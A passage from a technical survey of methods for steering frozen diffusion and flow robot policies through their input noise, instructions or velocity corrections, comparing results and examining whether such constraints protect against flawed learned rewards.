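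The number of candidates needed depends on how common good vectors are. On one LIBERO task with π0, more than half of 200 random vectors beat the base policy, so five draws would almost certainly include a good one. On Can, with a small diffusion policy, only 2.5 percent did, and it would take about 119 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. The robot also has to test each candidate several times, because a poor vector can score well by luck, and searches can fail to beat the base policy for this reason. On a task with a spoon and a towel, the main search found a vector that scored 90.7 percent, but three shorter searches averaged 79.9 percent, below the base policy's 82 percent.

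How the search compares with DSRL depends on the size of the noise. On Can, the search beat three of six reinforcement learning methods, but not DSRL. On three LIBERO tasks with π0, random search over all 1,600 entries of the noise needed about as many attempts as DSRL with repeated noise, while DSRL on the full noise failed to improve the policy. The search runs much faster, taking 15 minutes for a million simulated steps on Lift, compared with 345 minutes for DSRL. It also lets engineers rank the same recorded attempts by a different goal, such as speed, without running the robot again.

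A fixed vector fails when the right choice of noise depends on the situation. On Square, the best of up to 5,000 candidates scored 42.6 percent, below the base policy's 52.2. DSRL-NA nearly always succeeded on Square in NVIDIA's tests, so the fixed vector probably falls short because good noise there has to change as the arm moves. Good vectors also transfer poorly between tasks. One vector succeeded every time on two of ten LIBERO tasks and at most 42 percent of the time on the other eight. The search can also find vectors that perform badly. With one of the six vectors for picking up the block, the arm succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts.

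### Letting a critic guide every step

All these methods choose the starting noise and then let the base policy run. The method in *QPILOTS* (2026) does the reverse. It starts from ordinary Gaussian noise and uses a critic to adjust each denoising step after the first:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\left(v + \alpha\,\|v\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the base policy's velocity and $g$ is the direction in which $x_k$ should move to raise the critic's value. The critic's estimates are unreliable for half-finished actions, so the method first predicts the finished action from $x_k$ and evaluates that. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the movement along $g$ relative to the base policy's step.

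Trained on offline data and then online, QPILOTS averaged 90 percent success over 50 OGBench tasks, the best of the methods compared. It also matched or beat other run-time steering methods for a frozen π0.5 on six simulated tasks. A new critic can guide the same policy immediately because no new actor has to be trained. But the robot's computer needs access to the policy's intermediate steps and gradients. A bound on the starting noise also no longer limits where the action ends up, so only $\alpha$ limits how far a wrong critic can push it.

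### Comparing the options

| Method | Feedback | Robot time | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the noise | Reward | About 40 to 150 attempts on short tasks; gains most from more | About 10 s per batch | Actor follows critic errors to extreme noise |
| PPO on the noise | Reward | Many fresh attempts, so best in simulation | About 2 s per batch | Wastes data; too many updates can ruin it |
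| AWR on the noise | Success or failure, optionally corrections | Small batches | About 1 s per batch | Learns nothing without successes |
| UniSteer | Corrections and reward | About an hour per task, with an operator | About 0.1 s to invert each correction, plus actor and critic training | Poor noise labels for unusual corrections |
| FlowDAgger | Corrections and marked successes | 5 to 20 episodes with an operator | About 0.5 s to invert each correction; 8 GB of graphics memory | Copies the operator's errors; can disturb other skills |
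| Flow reversal steering | Rough directions from a person or model | About 10 successful episodes | Under a minute of training; 1 GB | Loses precision, even with expert guidance |
| One fixed noise vector | Score for each episode | 50 to 150 attempts on simple tasks | Only running the policy | Fails if good noise depends on the situation |
| QPILOTS | Critic trained on rewards | Enough attempts to train the critic | Extra gradient calculation at nearly every denoising step | Critic errors act directly on the action |

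## Telling whether a policy can be steered, and what to do if it cannot

The methods that choose only the starting noise all select from actions that the base policy can produce, so the frozen policy puts a ceiling on how much they can improve the robot. With a noise bound $b_{\mathcal{W}}$, the highest return that steering can reach from situation $s$ is

$$V^{\mathcal{W}}(s) = \max_{w \in [-b_{\mathcal{W}},\, b_{\mathcal{W}}]^d} \Big( r(s, f(s, w)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mathcal{W}}(s')\big] \Big),$$

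where $s'$ is the situation that follows the action $f(s, w)$. If this ceiling is far above the base policy's own average return, the policy is steerable on that task. If it is only slightly above, no amount of training on the noise will help much.

Nobody knows how to calculate, before training, how much steering can improve a policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no clear way to predict this, and that they can't guarantee every diffusion policy is steerable. They suspect that a policy trained on very narrow data may give the actor too few options to choose from.

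### What matters on one simulated task

To find out which properties of the base policy matter, they retrained it in several ways for the simulated Can task and steered each version with DSRL.

| Change to the base policy | Effect on steering |
|---|---|
| Width of the hidden layers | DSRL improved every size, though their initial success varied widely |
| Skill of the demonstrators (experienced, adequate or inexperienced) | Slower learning only with inexperienced demonstrators, with the same success soon afterwards |
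| Demonstrations from all three groups instead of one | No gain |
| 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 training epochs | Almost none |
| Number of denoising steps in training | Almost none |
| Number of denoising steps when the robot acts | Almost none |

Initial success did not reliably predict how well steering worked. Policies with layers of 512 and 1,024 units started at nearly the same success rate, but DSRL improved the larger one faster. Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that the larger network had captured a greater variety of useful behaviors. That may be right, but demonstrations from all three groups didn't help, even though they should also have added variety.

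Training the policy for three times as many epochs made hardly any difference to DSRL. This is reassuring, because a policy trained for too long may reproduce its demonstrations too closely and leave DSRL few different actions to choose from.

These experiments can't show whether steering has a low ceiling on success, because the Can task is easy and every version of the base policy sometimes solved it. Steering may still have hit a limit on speed, since the policy trained on inexperienced demonstrators took slightly longer than the others to complete the task after steering. In Physical Intelligence's Ethernet experiment, DSRL likewise matched a rival method's success rate but not its speed. An engineer who measures only success could miss this kind of limit.

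### How often random noise is good enough

*LoRN* includes a theorem on a related question: does a small random subspace of the noise still contain anything useful? The theorem uses the advantage of a noise vector, which is the expected gain from using that vector now and ordinary noise afterwards, compared with using ordinary noise throughout. For a given observation, let $p$ be the share of noise vectors of typical norm whose advantage is at least some positive threshold $\tau$. Then

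$$\Pr[\text{a random } r\text{-dimensional subspace contains none of them}] \le (1-p)^r.$$

The proof starts from the $r$ independent Gaussian vectors whose linear combinations make up the subspace. Rescaled to the typical norm, these vectors are independent random samples of noise that still lie in the subspace. Each sample misses the useful noise with probability $1-p$, and the subspace can miss it only if all $r$ samples do, so this happens with probability at most $(1-p)^r$.

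If a fifth of the noise is useful, a 32-dimensional subspace misses it with probability at most $0.8^{32}$, or about 0.08 percent. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the full noise vector, which helps explain how 32 numbers can steer a model with half a million noise entries.

The actor has to use the same subspace for every observation, so the NVIDIA team extends the result to many observations. If a fifth of the noise is useful for every observation, subspaces miss at most 0.08 percent of observations on average, and a given subspace has at least a 90 percent chance of missing no more than 0.8 percent.

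The guarantee weakens when useful noise is rare. With 32 dimensions, the upper bound on the probability of missing useful noise is 19 percent when $p$ is 5 percent, and 97 percent when $p$ is 0.1 percent. The true probability may be much lower, since the subspace contains many more vectors than the 32 in the proof.

The NVIDIA team hasn't measured $p$ on any robot task, so the 20 percent in the example is only an illustration. The theorem concerns only whether useful noise exists, and a noise actor still has to find it using an imperfect critic. The averages apply to observations that don't depend on the choice of subspace, such as those the base policy encounters, but a trained actor will take the robot into other situations. The proof assumes a fully random subspace at full steering strength, so it doesn't cover the repeated patterns the team used with π0.

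Another difficulty is that advantage is defined with the base policy taking over again after one decision. In the earlier example of five successive choices, each with a one-in-four chance, a correct first choice raises the chance of success from about 0.1 to 0.4 percent, so even the best noise has an advantage of only 0.3 percentage points. If the base policy can never complete the last stage, no noise vector has any advantage in the earlier stages, and $p$ is zero there.

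### A test before training

The same formula gives a simple test to run before training a noise actor. If a behavior appears with probability $p$ in an ordinary attempt, then $n$ independent attempts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the robot needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

attempts.

| Probability per attempt | Chance of not seeing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
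|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten failures in ten trials are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent, and 120 failures in 120 trials with a rate of up to 2.5 percent.

Testing each stage of a long task separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole task. In the example with five choices, the robot would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of completing the whole task once. If a person places the robot and the objects at the start of each stage, 11 attempts per stage, or 55 in all, give each stage the same chance of succeeding at least once. Separate tests also show which stage limits the robot's success.

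Some behaviors, such as reaching for the correct object, are visible in a single action chunk. An engineer can then generate 300 chunks from one recorded camera image, each with a different noise vector, and check whether any would move the robot toward the right place. At a tenth of a second per chunk, this takes half a minute, and the robot doesn't have to move.

The test should also include noise in the form that the actor will use, such as one short vector repeated across the chunk.

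If a behavior appears in the test, some noise can produce it, although the actor may still fail to learn when to use it. The absence of a behavior is harder to interpret, because an ideal flow has a noise vector for every action, so in theory the policy could still produce it. But if a movement needs noise that occurs once in a billion draws, an actor rewarded only for success will probably never find it, and the skill is missing for practical purposes.

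### Rare skills and missing ones

The NVIDIA team's experiments with a two-armed robot show how similar a rare skill and a missing one can look. Two tasks, putting a cube in a bowl and putting a marker in a cup, used GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot model that NVIDIA has released. The third used π0.5 and required the left arm to pick up a cube and pass it to the right arm, which then had to put it in a bowl. The released model failed all ten physical trials on each task.

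| Task and model | Released model, simulation | Released model, robot | After steering, simulation | After steering, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube to bowl, GR00T N1.7 | 19.2% | 0/10 | 43.8% | 6/10 |
| Marker to cup, GR00T N1.7 | 3.8% | 0/10 | 39.6% | 4/10 |
| Cube handover, π0.5 | 0/120 | 0/10 | 73.6%, with fine-tuning first | 8/10, with fine-tuning first |

The tasks differed in simulation in ways the physical trials couldn't show. In simulation, GR00T N1.7 occasionally completed the first two. With the same success rates on the robot, it would still have failed ten times in a row 12 percent of the time with the cube and 68 percent of the time with the marker. The team trained the noise actor only in simulation, so it had those successes to learn from. For the marker task, the team also rewarded partial progress, such as touching, grasping and lifting the marker, so the actor could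 learn from failed attempts too.

DSRL trained in the same simulation succeeded in 4 of 10 physical trials on each of these two tasks, so the improvement didn't depend on LoRN's way of building the noise. If steering had no effect, a gap of 0 versus 6 successes would occur about 1 percent of the time, and a gap of 0 versus 4 about 9 percent of the time.

For the handover, the team first used 50 scripted demonstrations from the simulator to fine-tune the part of π0.5 that generates actions. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 43.6 percent of simulated attempts and 3 of 10 physical ones. The team then froze the policy and trained a noise actor, which raised success to 73.6 percent in simulation and 8 of 10 in physical attempts. With only ten physical attempts in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time.

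Nobody tried to steer the original π0.5 on the handover, so the experiment doesn't prove that steering would have failed. But the skill was almost certainly rarer than the marker skill. If π0.5 had succeeded at the handover in 3.8 percent of simulated attempts, the chance of 120 failures in a row would have been less than 1 percent. The NVIDIA team concludes that steering cannot directly teach a frozen model a skill it lacks.

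A policy that scores zero on the whole task may still be steerable, since several of the OGBench base policies that scored zero improved greatly with steering. If a necessary stage of the task never appears in the policy's behavior, collecting fifty demonstrations is a modest amount of work. The robot then stays near a policy that has learned from both the old and new demonstrations, so if the demonstrations are bad, steering starts from bad behavior.

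### Changing the instruction

Sometimes a VLA has the right skill but doesn't use it when given the task instruction. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to put a hammer on a plate and then pick up a mushroom. Given that instruction, the VLA put the mushroom on the plate and grabbed a spoon. It could pick up the hammer when the instruction was to move down and grasp, with no object named.

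Their method, semantic action reinforcement learning (SARL), therefore learns which instruction to give at each moment. A separate vision-language model looks at the camera image and proposes a few candidate instructions, up to nine on the real robot. A critic $Q(s, \ell)$ estimates the return from giving instruction $\ell$ in situation $s$, and SARL picks an instruction with probability

$$\pi(\ell \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{Q(s, \ell')}}.$$

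The VLA carries out the instruction, and the critic learns from the reward as usual. To keep the problem small, SARL stores the first 32 to 100 instructions that come up and then chooses only from those.

Bhatia and colleagues tested SARL with versions of π0.5 on four multi-step tasks with a WidowX arm and on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. On some tasks, SARL raised success from near zero to as much as 80 percent within 60 to 100 episodes. DSRL and residual reinforcement learning made no progress on several of them, and did well mainly where the original instruction already led to nearly successful behavior. SARL clearly beat a vision-language model that chose instructions on its own, because some of that model's choices sounded sensible but had bad effects. For example, when told to drop a piece of sushi in a bowl, the VLA let go of it too early.

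The comparison with DSRL wasn't entirely even. On the real robot, SARL and residual learning each started with three demonstrations per task, while DSRL had none. Bhatia and colleagues say DSRL can't use demonstrations because it learns from noise vectors, but this is true only of DSRL-SAC. In simulation, SARL made five decisions in a full 600-step episode and DSRL made 60, so tracing a success back to its causes was much easier with SARL. SARL could also return the arm to its starting position with a special command.

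Still, the hammer example shows a weakness of noise steering. If the instruction makes the VLA reach for the wrong object in nearly every sample, a noise actor has little good behavior to select. SARL is also limited, because it needs a VLA that responds to different instructions with different movements. No method succeeded on four of the ten LIBERO tasks.

SARL keeps the VLA's weights frozen and doesn't need unusual noise, so each movement is one the VLA would ordinarily make in response to some instruction. But that instruction may not match the one for the task, because the learned policy may give any command on its list if that brings reward. People can read the list and delete commands they don't want, which they can't do with noise vectors. The method is slow because the vision-language model has to keep proposing instructions while the robot works.

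### Correcting the velocity field

Proxy policy steering (PPS) uses demonstrations to change the path from noise to action. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Policy Steering*, train two small networks, each about 1 percent of the size of π0.5. The first, the reference proxy, learns to imitate the frozen policy's velocities on observations from the new task. The second, the task proxy, starts as a copy of the first and then trains on 50 demonstrations. At every denoising step, the robot's computer adds the difference between them to the base policy's velocity:

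$$v = v_{\text{base}} + \gamma_{\text{P}}\,(v_{\text{task}} - v_{\text{ref}}).$$

$\gamma_{\text{P}}$ sets the strength of the correction, and Ning and colleagues use 0.4 for every task. A small network imitates π0.5 imperfectly, but the task proxy starts as a copy of the reference proxy, so the two share most of their errors, and subtracting one's output from the other's largely cancels them. In simulation, PPS succeeded 64 percent of the time. Subtracting the base policy's velocity instead of the reference proxy's lowered this to 55 percent, and training the task proxy from scratch lowered it to 48 percent.

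Across eight real and four simulated tasks, PPS raised π0.5's average success rate by 55 percentage points. It improved success even on four real tasks that the base policy never solved: loading a coffee machine, folding jeans, putting a flower in a vase and putting toy cars away in a drawer. DSRL did not improve success on these four tasks, but it did on wiping a pot with a tissue, which the base policy sometimes solved.

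The four zeros are weak evidence that noise steering couldn't have worked, since each comes from ten attempts. Ning and colleagues also ran only the offline version of DSRL, which doesn't learn from new trials. They stopped its training after 1,000 steps because it became unstable on the small dataset, whereas the other methods trained for 20,000. The experiment mainly shows that PPS makes much better use of a few dozen demonstrations.

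To see how far PPS can move a policy, suppose the reference proxy imitates the base policy perfectly. The distribution that PPS aims for is then

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid o)^{1-\gamma_{\text{P}}}\;\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid o)^{\gamma_{\text{P}}}.$$

Suppose a robot has two possible behaviors, one good and one bad, and the task proxy chooses the good one 90 percent of the time. If the base policy chooses the good one 1 percent of the time, PPS with a strength of 0.4 raises this to about 13 percent. If the base policy chooses it once in a million times, the same strength raises this to only 0.06 percent. At a strength of 1, the base policy has no effect, and the good behavior occurs 90 percent of the time in both cases.

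By this formula, the successes at a strength of 0.4 suggest that the base policy's useful movements were uncommon but not extremely rare. The formula is only a guide, because adding velocities does not sample exactly from this distribution.

With PPS, as with QPILOTS, a bound on the starting noise no longer limits the robot's actions. The strength $\gamma_{\text{P}}$ and the quality of the demonstrations limit them instead. The base policy stays in control where the two proxies agree, which seems to preserve some useful behavior. When someone disturbed the robot or its objects during an attempt, PPS's success rate fell by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 15.8 for a version of π0.5 retrained with LoRA. PPS also needs the base policy's velocity at each denoising step, so an interface that accepts a noise vector and returns only the finished action isn't enough.

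### Correcting the finished action

Residual correction lets the base policy finish its action and then adds a small learned change:

$$a = f(o, w) + \delta(o, f(o, w)), \qquad |\delta_i| \le c.$$

This can be the best solution if the robot does roughly the right thing but misses by a few millimeters. RLT and PARTS, which did better than DSRL on cable tasks, both work this way. The limit $c$ is also easy to understand, since no single command can differ from the base policy's by more than $c$.

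A small correction can't turn a movement toward the spoon into a movement toward the hammer. On the real WidowX, Bhatia and colleagues limited each correction to 0.003, and they say the method explores a narrow funnel around the base policy's actions. Ning and colleagues found that a learned correction did worse than a small policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, probably because the base policy had already committed to the wrong movement.

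Results are mixed even where the base policy does roughly the right thing. Zhu and colleagues found that DSRL learned significantly faster than residual reinforcement learning when π0's action chunks arrived with a delay. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulation, the residual method ResiP succeeded 96 percent of the time on Can, but only 76 percent on Square and 50 percent on the two-armed Transport task. DPPO, which retrains the diffusion policy itself, reached at least 90 percent on all three.

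Residual correction keeps the robot's commands close to the base policy's, but it can still produce actions unlike those in the demonstrations. The correction can point in any direction within its size limit, including directions in which the demonstrators never varied. Small corrections can also add up. If each command is a relative movement of the gripper and the correction always adds 3 millimeters in the same direction, the gripper could be 36 centimeters off course after 120 commands, unless the base policy compensates.

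### Retraining the whole policy

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *OGPO* that steering and residual methods learn quickly when the base policy already covers the best actions, but have trouble exploring new behavior. Their alternative, off-policy generative policy optimization, retrains all the policy's weights and is meant to need fewer robot trials than DPPO.

OGPO takes advantage of the fact that moving a robot is expensive while generating actions on a computer is cheap. As in DSRL-NA, a critic learns the value of real actions from stored experience. For each stored situation $s$, the current policy then generates $N$ action chunks, and the critic compares each with the average:

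$$\hat{A}_j = Q(s, a_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(s, a_i).$$

The update uses PPO's clipped objective to make the denoising steps that led to above-average chunks more likely. The robot doesn't have to try any of these chunks. The method also doesn't need to backpropagate through the chain of denoising steps. When Patil and colleagues tried that, the gradients exploded.

In simulation, OGPO fine-tuned even poorly trained policies to nearly full success with no expert demonstrations in its replay buffer. Patil and colleagues know of no other method that had done this. They report that OGPO far outperformed steering and residual correction. Their baselines include DSRL+, a strengthened version of DSRL, which makes the comparison more informative than one with a hastily tuned DSRL. Three of the paper's authors also helped develop DSRL.

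Sohal and colleagues improved DPPO in a different way. DPPO gives every denoising step behind an action the same credit for the result, apart from a fixed weight that depends on the step's position. Their method, denoising intermediate advantage (DIA), learns the expected value of a half-finished action $x_k$,

$$V_k(s, x_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a) \mid s, x_k\right],$$

and uses the change from one step to the next, $V_{k+1} - V_k$, as extra credit for that step. If the policy commits to the correct object in its third denoising step, for example, that step gets most of the credit.

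On Transport, DIA and DPPO had almost the same success rates, at 91 and 90 percent, but DIA's return was 23 percent higher. Sohal and colleagues found that DIA reached success sooner. On a simulated lamp assembly, DIA raised the success rate from 35 to 47 percent.

The kitchen tasks are the most relevant to the ceiling because some of their demonstrations rarely or never show the required subtasks together. In the hardest version, DIA completed an average of 3.71 of four subtasks, compared with 3.00 for DPPO. DIA found subtask orders that DPPO missed, and its policies could move further from the original behavior. But the demonstrations did include the individual subtasks. DIA's main comparisons also leave out DSRL, so they don't show whether steering could have found the same sequences.

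Retraining tends to need more trials than working with a frozen policy. In *Beyond Noise Steering*, DPPO improved more slowly on Lift, Can and Square than the paper's own method, which keeps the diffusion policy frozen. OGPO narrows this gap by reusing old data, but Patil and colleagues had to add several safeguards to stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors, such as training it to keep imitating its own successful attempts.

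Of all these methods, retraining does the least to keep the robot close to the demonstrated behavior. The original policy supplies the starting weights, but nothing in the basic objective then pulls the robot back toward the demonstrations. PPO's clipping limits only the size of each update. Retraining can also degrade other skills, as it did in the hammer experiment by Murray and colleagues.

An engineer can restore a density constraint by adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy. Sohal and colleagues mention DPOK, which does this for image generators. The engineer then has to tune the penalty's weight, and too high a weight discourages the new behavior that retraining was meant to produce.

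## Whether the constraint protects against a wrong reward

Noise steering makes a robot better at whatever its reward measures, and the reward may be wrong. A camera-based reward model can mistake one drawer for another, and a simple success check doesn't detect a glass that the arm knocks over on the way. Keeping the base policy's weights frozen may limit the damage such mistakes can do.

### The case for protection

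A noise actor can't send the motors arbitrary commands. Suppose that hitting the table shakes the camera and makes the reward model score the attempt too highly. An algorithm that learns motor commands directly might find this exploit early, while its movements are still random, but a noise actor can find it only if the base policy hits the table for some noise within the bound.

The search is also small. For π0, the actor chooses 32 numbers per decision, whereas retraining can change 3.3 billion weights. Real robots make few attempts. If the base policy does something harmful but well rewarded once in 1,000 episodes, 150 episodes with ordinary noise have only a 14 percent chance of including it.

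As Wagenmaker and colleagues argued, DSRL-NA's action critic only has to evaluate familiar actions, so the actor has less opportunity to exploit false values for untried ones. This helps when the critic predicts the reward badly, but not when the reward itself is wrong, because an accurate critic then passes the error on to the actor.

### Ordinary actions, extraordinary episodes

The frozen policy and the noise bound restrict each decision separately, and neither keeps a running total. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the decisions add up. Let $P_\pi$ and $P_\mu$ be the distributions of whole episodes under the steered policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\mu$. The physics is the same for both, so it cancels, and

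$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim P_\pi}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

Suppose that at every decision, the base policy has a 10 percent chance of making a movement that nudges a mug slightly toward the edge of the table. An actor that picks this movement once is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the base policy. An actor that picks it 50 times in a row pushes the mug onto the floor, even though each movement is usual for the base policy. That actor is 115 nats away, and the base policy would produce the same sequence with probability $10^{-50}$.

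Long before that, the robot may be in situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it means little to claim that every noise vector leads to a demonstrated kind of action. The network still outputs an action there, but even ordinary noise doesn't guarantee a sensible one. Errors also compound this way in other cloned policies, but here optimizing the reward can push the robot away from familiar situations.

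A demonstrated action can also be harmful in the wrong context, such as opening the gripper above the floor instead of above a bowl. The base policy learned from its demonstrations when to open the gripper, but the actor's role is to change such choices.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues studied a mistake of this kind in *CriticHack* (2026). A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer with the upper one already partly open. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy with rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instruction. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of episodes, and in 14.1 percent it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The table shows how training with different rewards changed these rates, in percentage points.

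| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

From the success rate alone, an engineer would have thought training with Robometer was going well. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures achieved little and were easy to recognize. Robometer scored successes higher than wrong-drawer failures only 54 percent of the time.

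The problem also occurred on a physical Franka arm. In 120 trials, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.0 percent for policies trained on true completion.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximizes the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy, the best possible distribution over episodes $\tau$ is

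$$p^{*}(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the initial distribution. A type of episode therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the episodes it can replace. It doesn't have to score higher than a success.

Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.6, all other failures score 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. These scores are invented, but the initial rates are real. The formula raises successes from 17 to 47 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 38 percent. The new distribution is only 0.6 nats from the old one.

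In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent in the predicted arrangement but did not raise it in the other two. The check needs episodes only from the initial policy, so an engineer can run it before training a noise actor, but someone has to label the different kinds of failure.

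These experiments retrained all 251.7 million weights of the denoising network, so they don't directly test noise steering. But freezing the weights would not have ruled out this failure, because the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one episode in seven. A policy that always opened the wrong drawer would be only about 2 nats from the initial one over a whole episode.

Even a very small search space can contain behavior that is wrongly rewarded. Luo and colleagues also used a version with a frozen network, in which a small selector chooses among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one episode, the robot opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, and Robometer scored this as highly as opening the correct drawer. Across the episodes from this version, the success test that Robometer's developers recommend classified 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but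 only 73 percent of real successes.

### Noise steering with learned rewards

Lee and colleagues used DSRL with learned rewards from a vision-language model, which they trained to score videos of three Robomimic tasks either as success or failure or on a five-point scale of progress. DSRL learned almost as well with the progress scores as with the simulator's true reward, but did significantly worse with the success-or-failure scores.

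Lee and colleagues also ran DSRL with reward models of varying accuracy. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the robot's final success was 0.83, so DSRL was still sensitive to errors in the reward even though the policy was frozen. But they measured only success. A low success rate may mean that the robot learned something harmful or that it learned nothing, which are very different outcomes for safety.

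On a real arm, DSRL learned better with the paper's own reward model than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Of the three options, it learned best with a person's judgments.

A bad enough reward model can make training useless. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on rewards from a general vision-language model, without examples. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task. In one nut-assembly episode, for instance, the model marked the task as successful before the robot had finished.

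### How strongly the actor concentrates

The effect of a small error in the reward depends on how strongly the actor favors the option that looks best. Simsir and Oguz's experiments are relevant here, although they aimed to preserve variety and used correct rewards.

In their simplest test, a point moves around a square for up to 20 steps. There are four goals, one toward each corner, and all are worth the same. They trained a diffusion policy on a million examples of noisy moves toward the nearest goal, and from the center it reached all four. They then trained it further in three ways:

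- DSRL, with a noise bound of 1.5, went to a single goal almost immediately.
- DPPO, which changes the policy's weights, ended up visiting only some of the goals.
- LP-DS, which penalizes large shifts in the noise, depended on its target $\delta$. At 0.01 it still reached several goals, though on looser paths. At 0.05 the paths were more direct and still led to several goals. At 0.1 it went to only one.

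The reward favored no goal over the others, so the optimization caused the collapse. SAC's entropy term did not prevent it in DSRL. If an error in the reward had favored one goal even slightly, an actor this concentrated would probably have gone to that goal every time.

The LP-DS results also show that a tight limit on each decision can be loose over an episode. A target of $\delta = 0.1$ allows roughly 0.05 nats per decision if $\delta$ limits the summed squared shift. Over 20 steps, each with a new choice of noise, this adds up to 1 nat, which is enough to raise the share of episodes that reach one particular goal from 25 percent to about 91 percent. If $\delta$ is an average over the noise entries, as in the released code, the limit is even looser.

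Results were similar on a longer task in which a robot has to get around obstacles. After 50,000 steps, DSRL used a single dominant path. LP-DS kept a broad set of routes with a target of 0.01 and several with 0.05, but concentrated on a narrow route with 0.3. The larger targets preserved less variety but led to better final performance. The usual target of 0.35 is higher than any that preserved several routes here, so LP-DS may not preserve variety at that setting.

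They also measured the entropy of the actions on the task where a simulated hand turns a pen. They drew many actions from the policy for a given situation and estimated the entropy from the distances between neighboring samples. Both steering methods reduced the entropy, DSRL more than LP-DS. DPPO stayed close to the base policy's entropy throughout, even though it is the only one of the three that changes the weights.

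This is good evidence that freezing the weights doesn't preserve the variety of a policy's behavior. But it isn't evidence that DPPO stays closer to the demonstrations. Entropy measures only how spread out the actions are, so a policy could move all its actions somewhere new and keep the same entropy. DPPO also learns more slowly, so it may simply have changed less by the end of the experiment.

### What a KL penalty would change

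Under an explicit KL penalty, the effect of a reward error depends on its size. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in favor of one goal raises the odds of choosing it by only about 10 percent. A support constraint lets the actor choose the option with the highest reward every time, however small the difference.

A limit on the KL divergence of whole episodes also restricts long sequences of unusual choices. How well it protects against a harmful behavior depends heavily on how often the base policy already behaves that way. The table shows how often a policy could do so while staying within 2 nats of the base policy per episode.

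| Harmful behavior | Frequency under the base policy | Highest frequency within 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging the mug 50 times in a row | $10^{-50}$ | 1.8% |
| A one-in-a-million accident | 0.0001% | 18% |
| Opening the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 100% |

The limit nearly rules out the first behavior but does not restrict the last. Even in the middle row, an accident that almost never happened could occur in nearly a fifth of episodes. A limit of 2.3 nats on each decision, by contrast, would allow the mug to fall in every episode.

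A KL limit also restricts good and bad changes alike. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained with Robometer had about the same KL divergence from the initial policy as policies trained with rewards that did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Correcting the reward worked much better. They re-rendered each episode with every object the instruction didn't mention in its original place, so that pulling out the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success then rose as much as with the true reward, and wrong-drawer failures hardly increased.

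*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also raises a theoretical objection to relying on KL penalties. It treats the reward as the true value plus an error. If large errors are sufficiently rare (a light-tailed error), weakening the penalty can still lead to policies with a very high true value, but if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high reward with a true value no higher than the base policy's.

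For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a heavy tail. Errors above a million then occur once in $10^{12}$ episodes. A policy that produces them in 1 percent of its episodes gains at least 10,000 in average reward, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.22 nats. If the error instead follows a standard Gaussian, an equally rare error is only about 7, and producing such errors in 1 percent of episodes gains about 0.07. The penalty outweighs the gain in the Gaussian case once $\beta$ is above about a third, but $\beta$ would have to be above 45,000 in the heavy-tailed case.

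Kwa and colleagues measured reward models used to train language models and found that they looked light-tailed. Many robot rewards can't have the extreme form of this problem because they are limited to values between 0 and 1. A critic's estimates usually have no such limit, so its errors could behave more like the heavy-tailed case. The drawer experiment shows that even a bounded reward can cause trouble when its error is common.

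### Adding safety terms to the noise search

If the base policy can produce harmful actions, one remedy is to rule them out explicitly. Lu and colleagues point out that a guarantee about collisions or forces would need assumptions about the policy, the environment, the controller and which states count as safe. INSPO, a method from September 2026, makes some of these assumptions explicit. It gives the robot a list of constraints and a model of how its actions change its state (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*).

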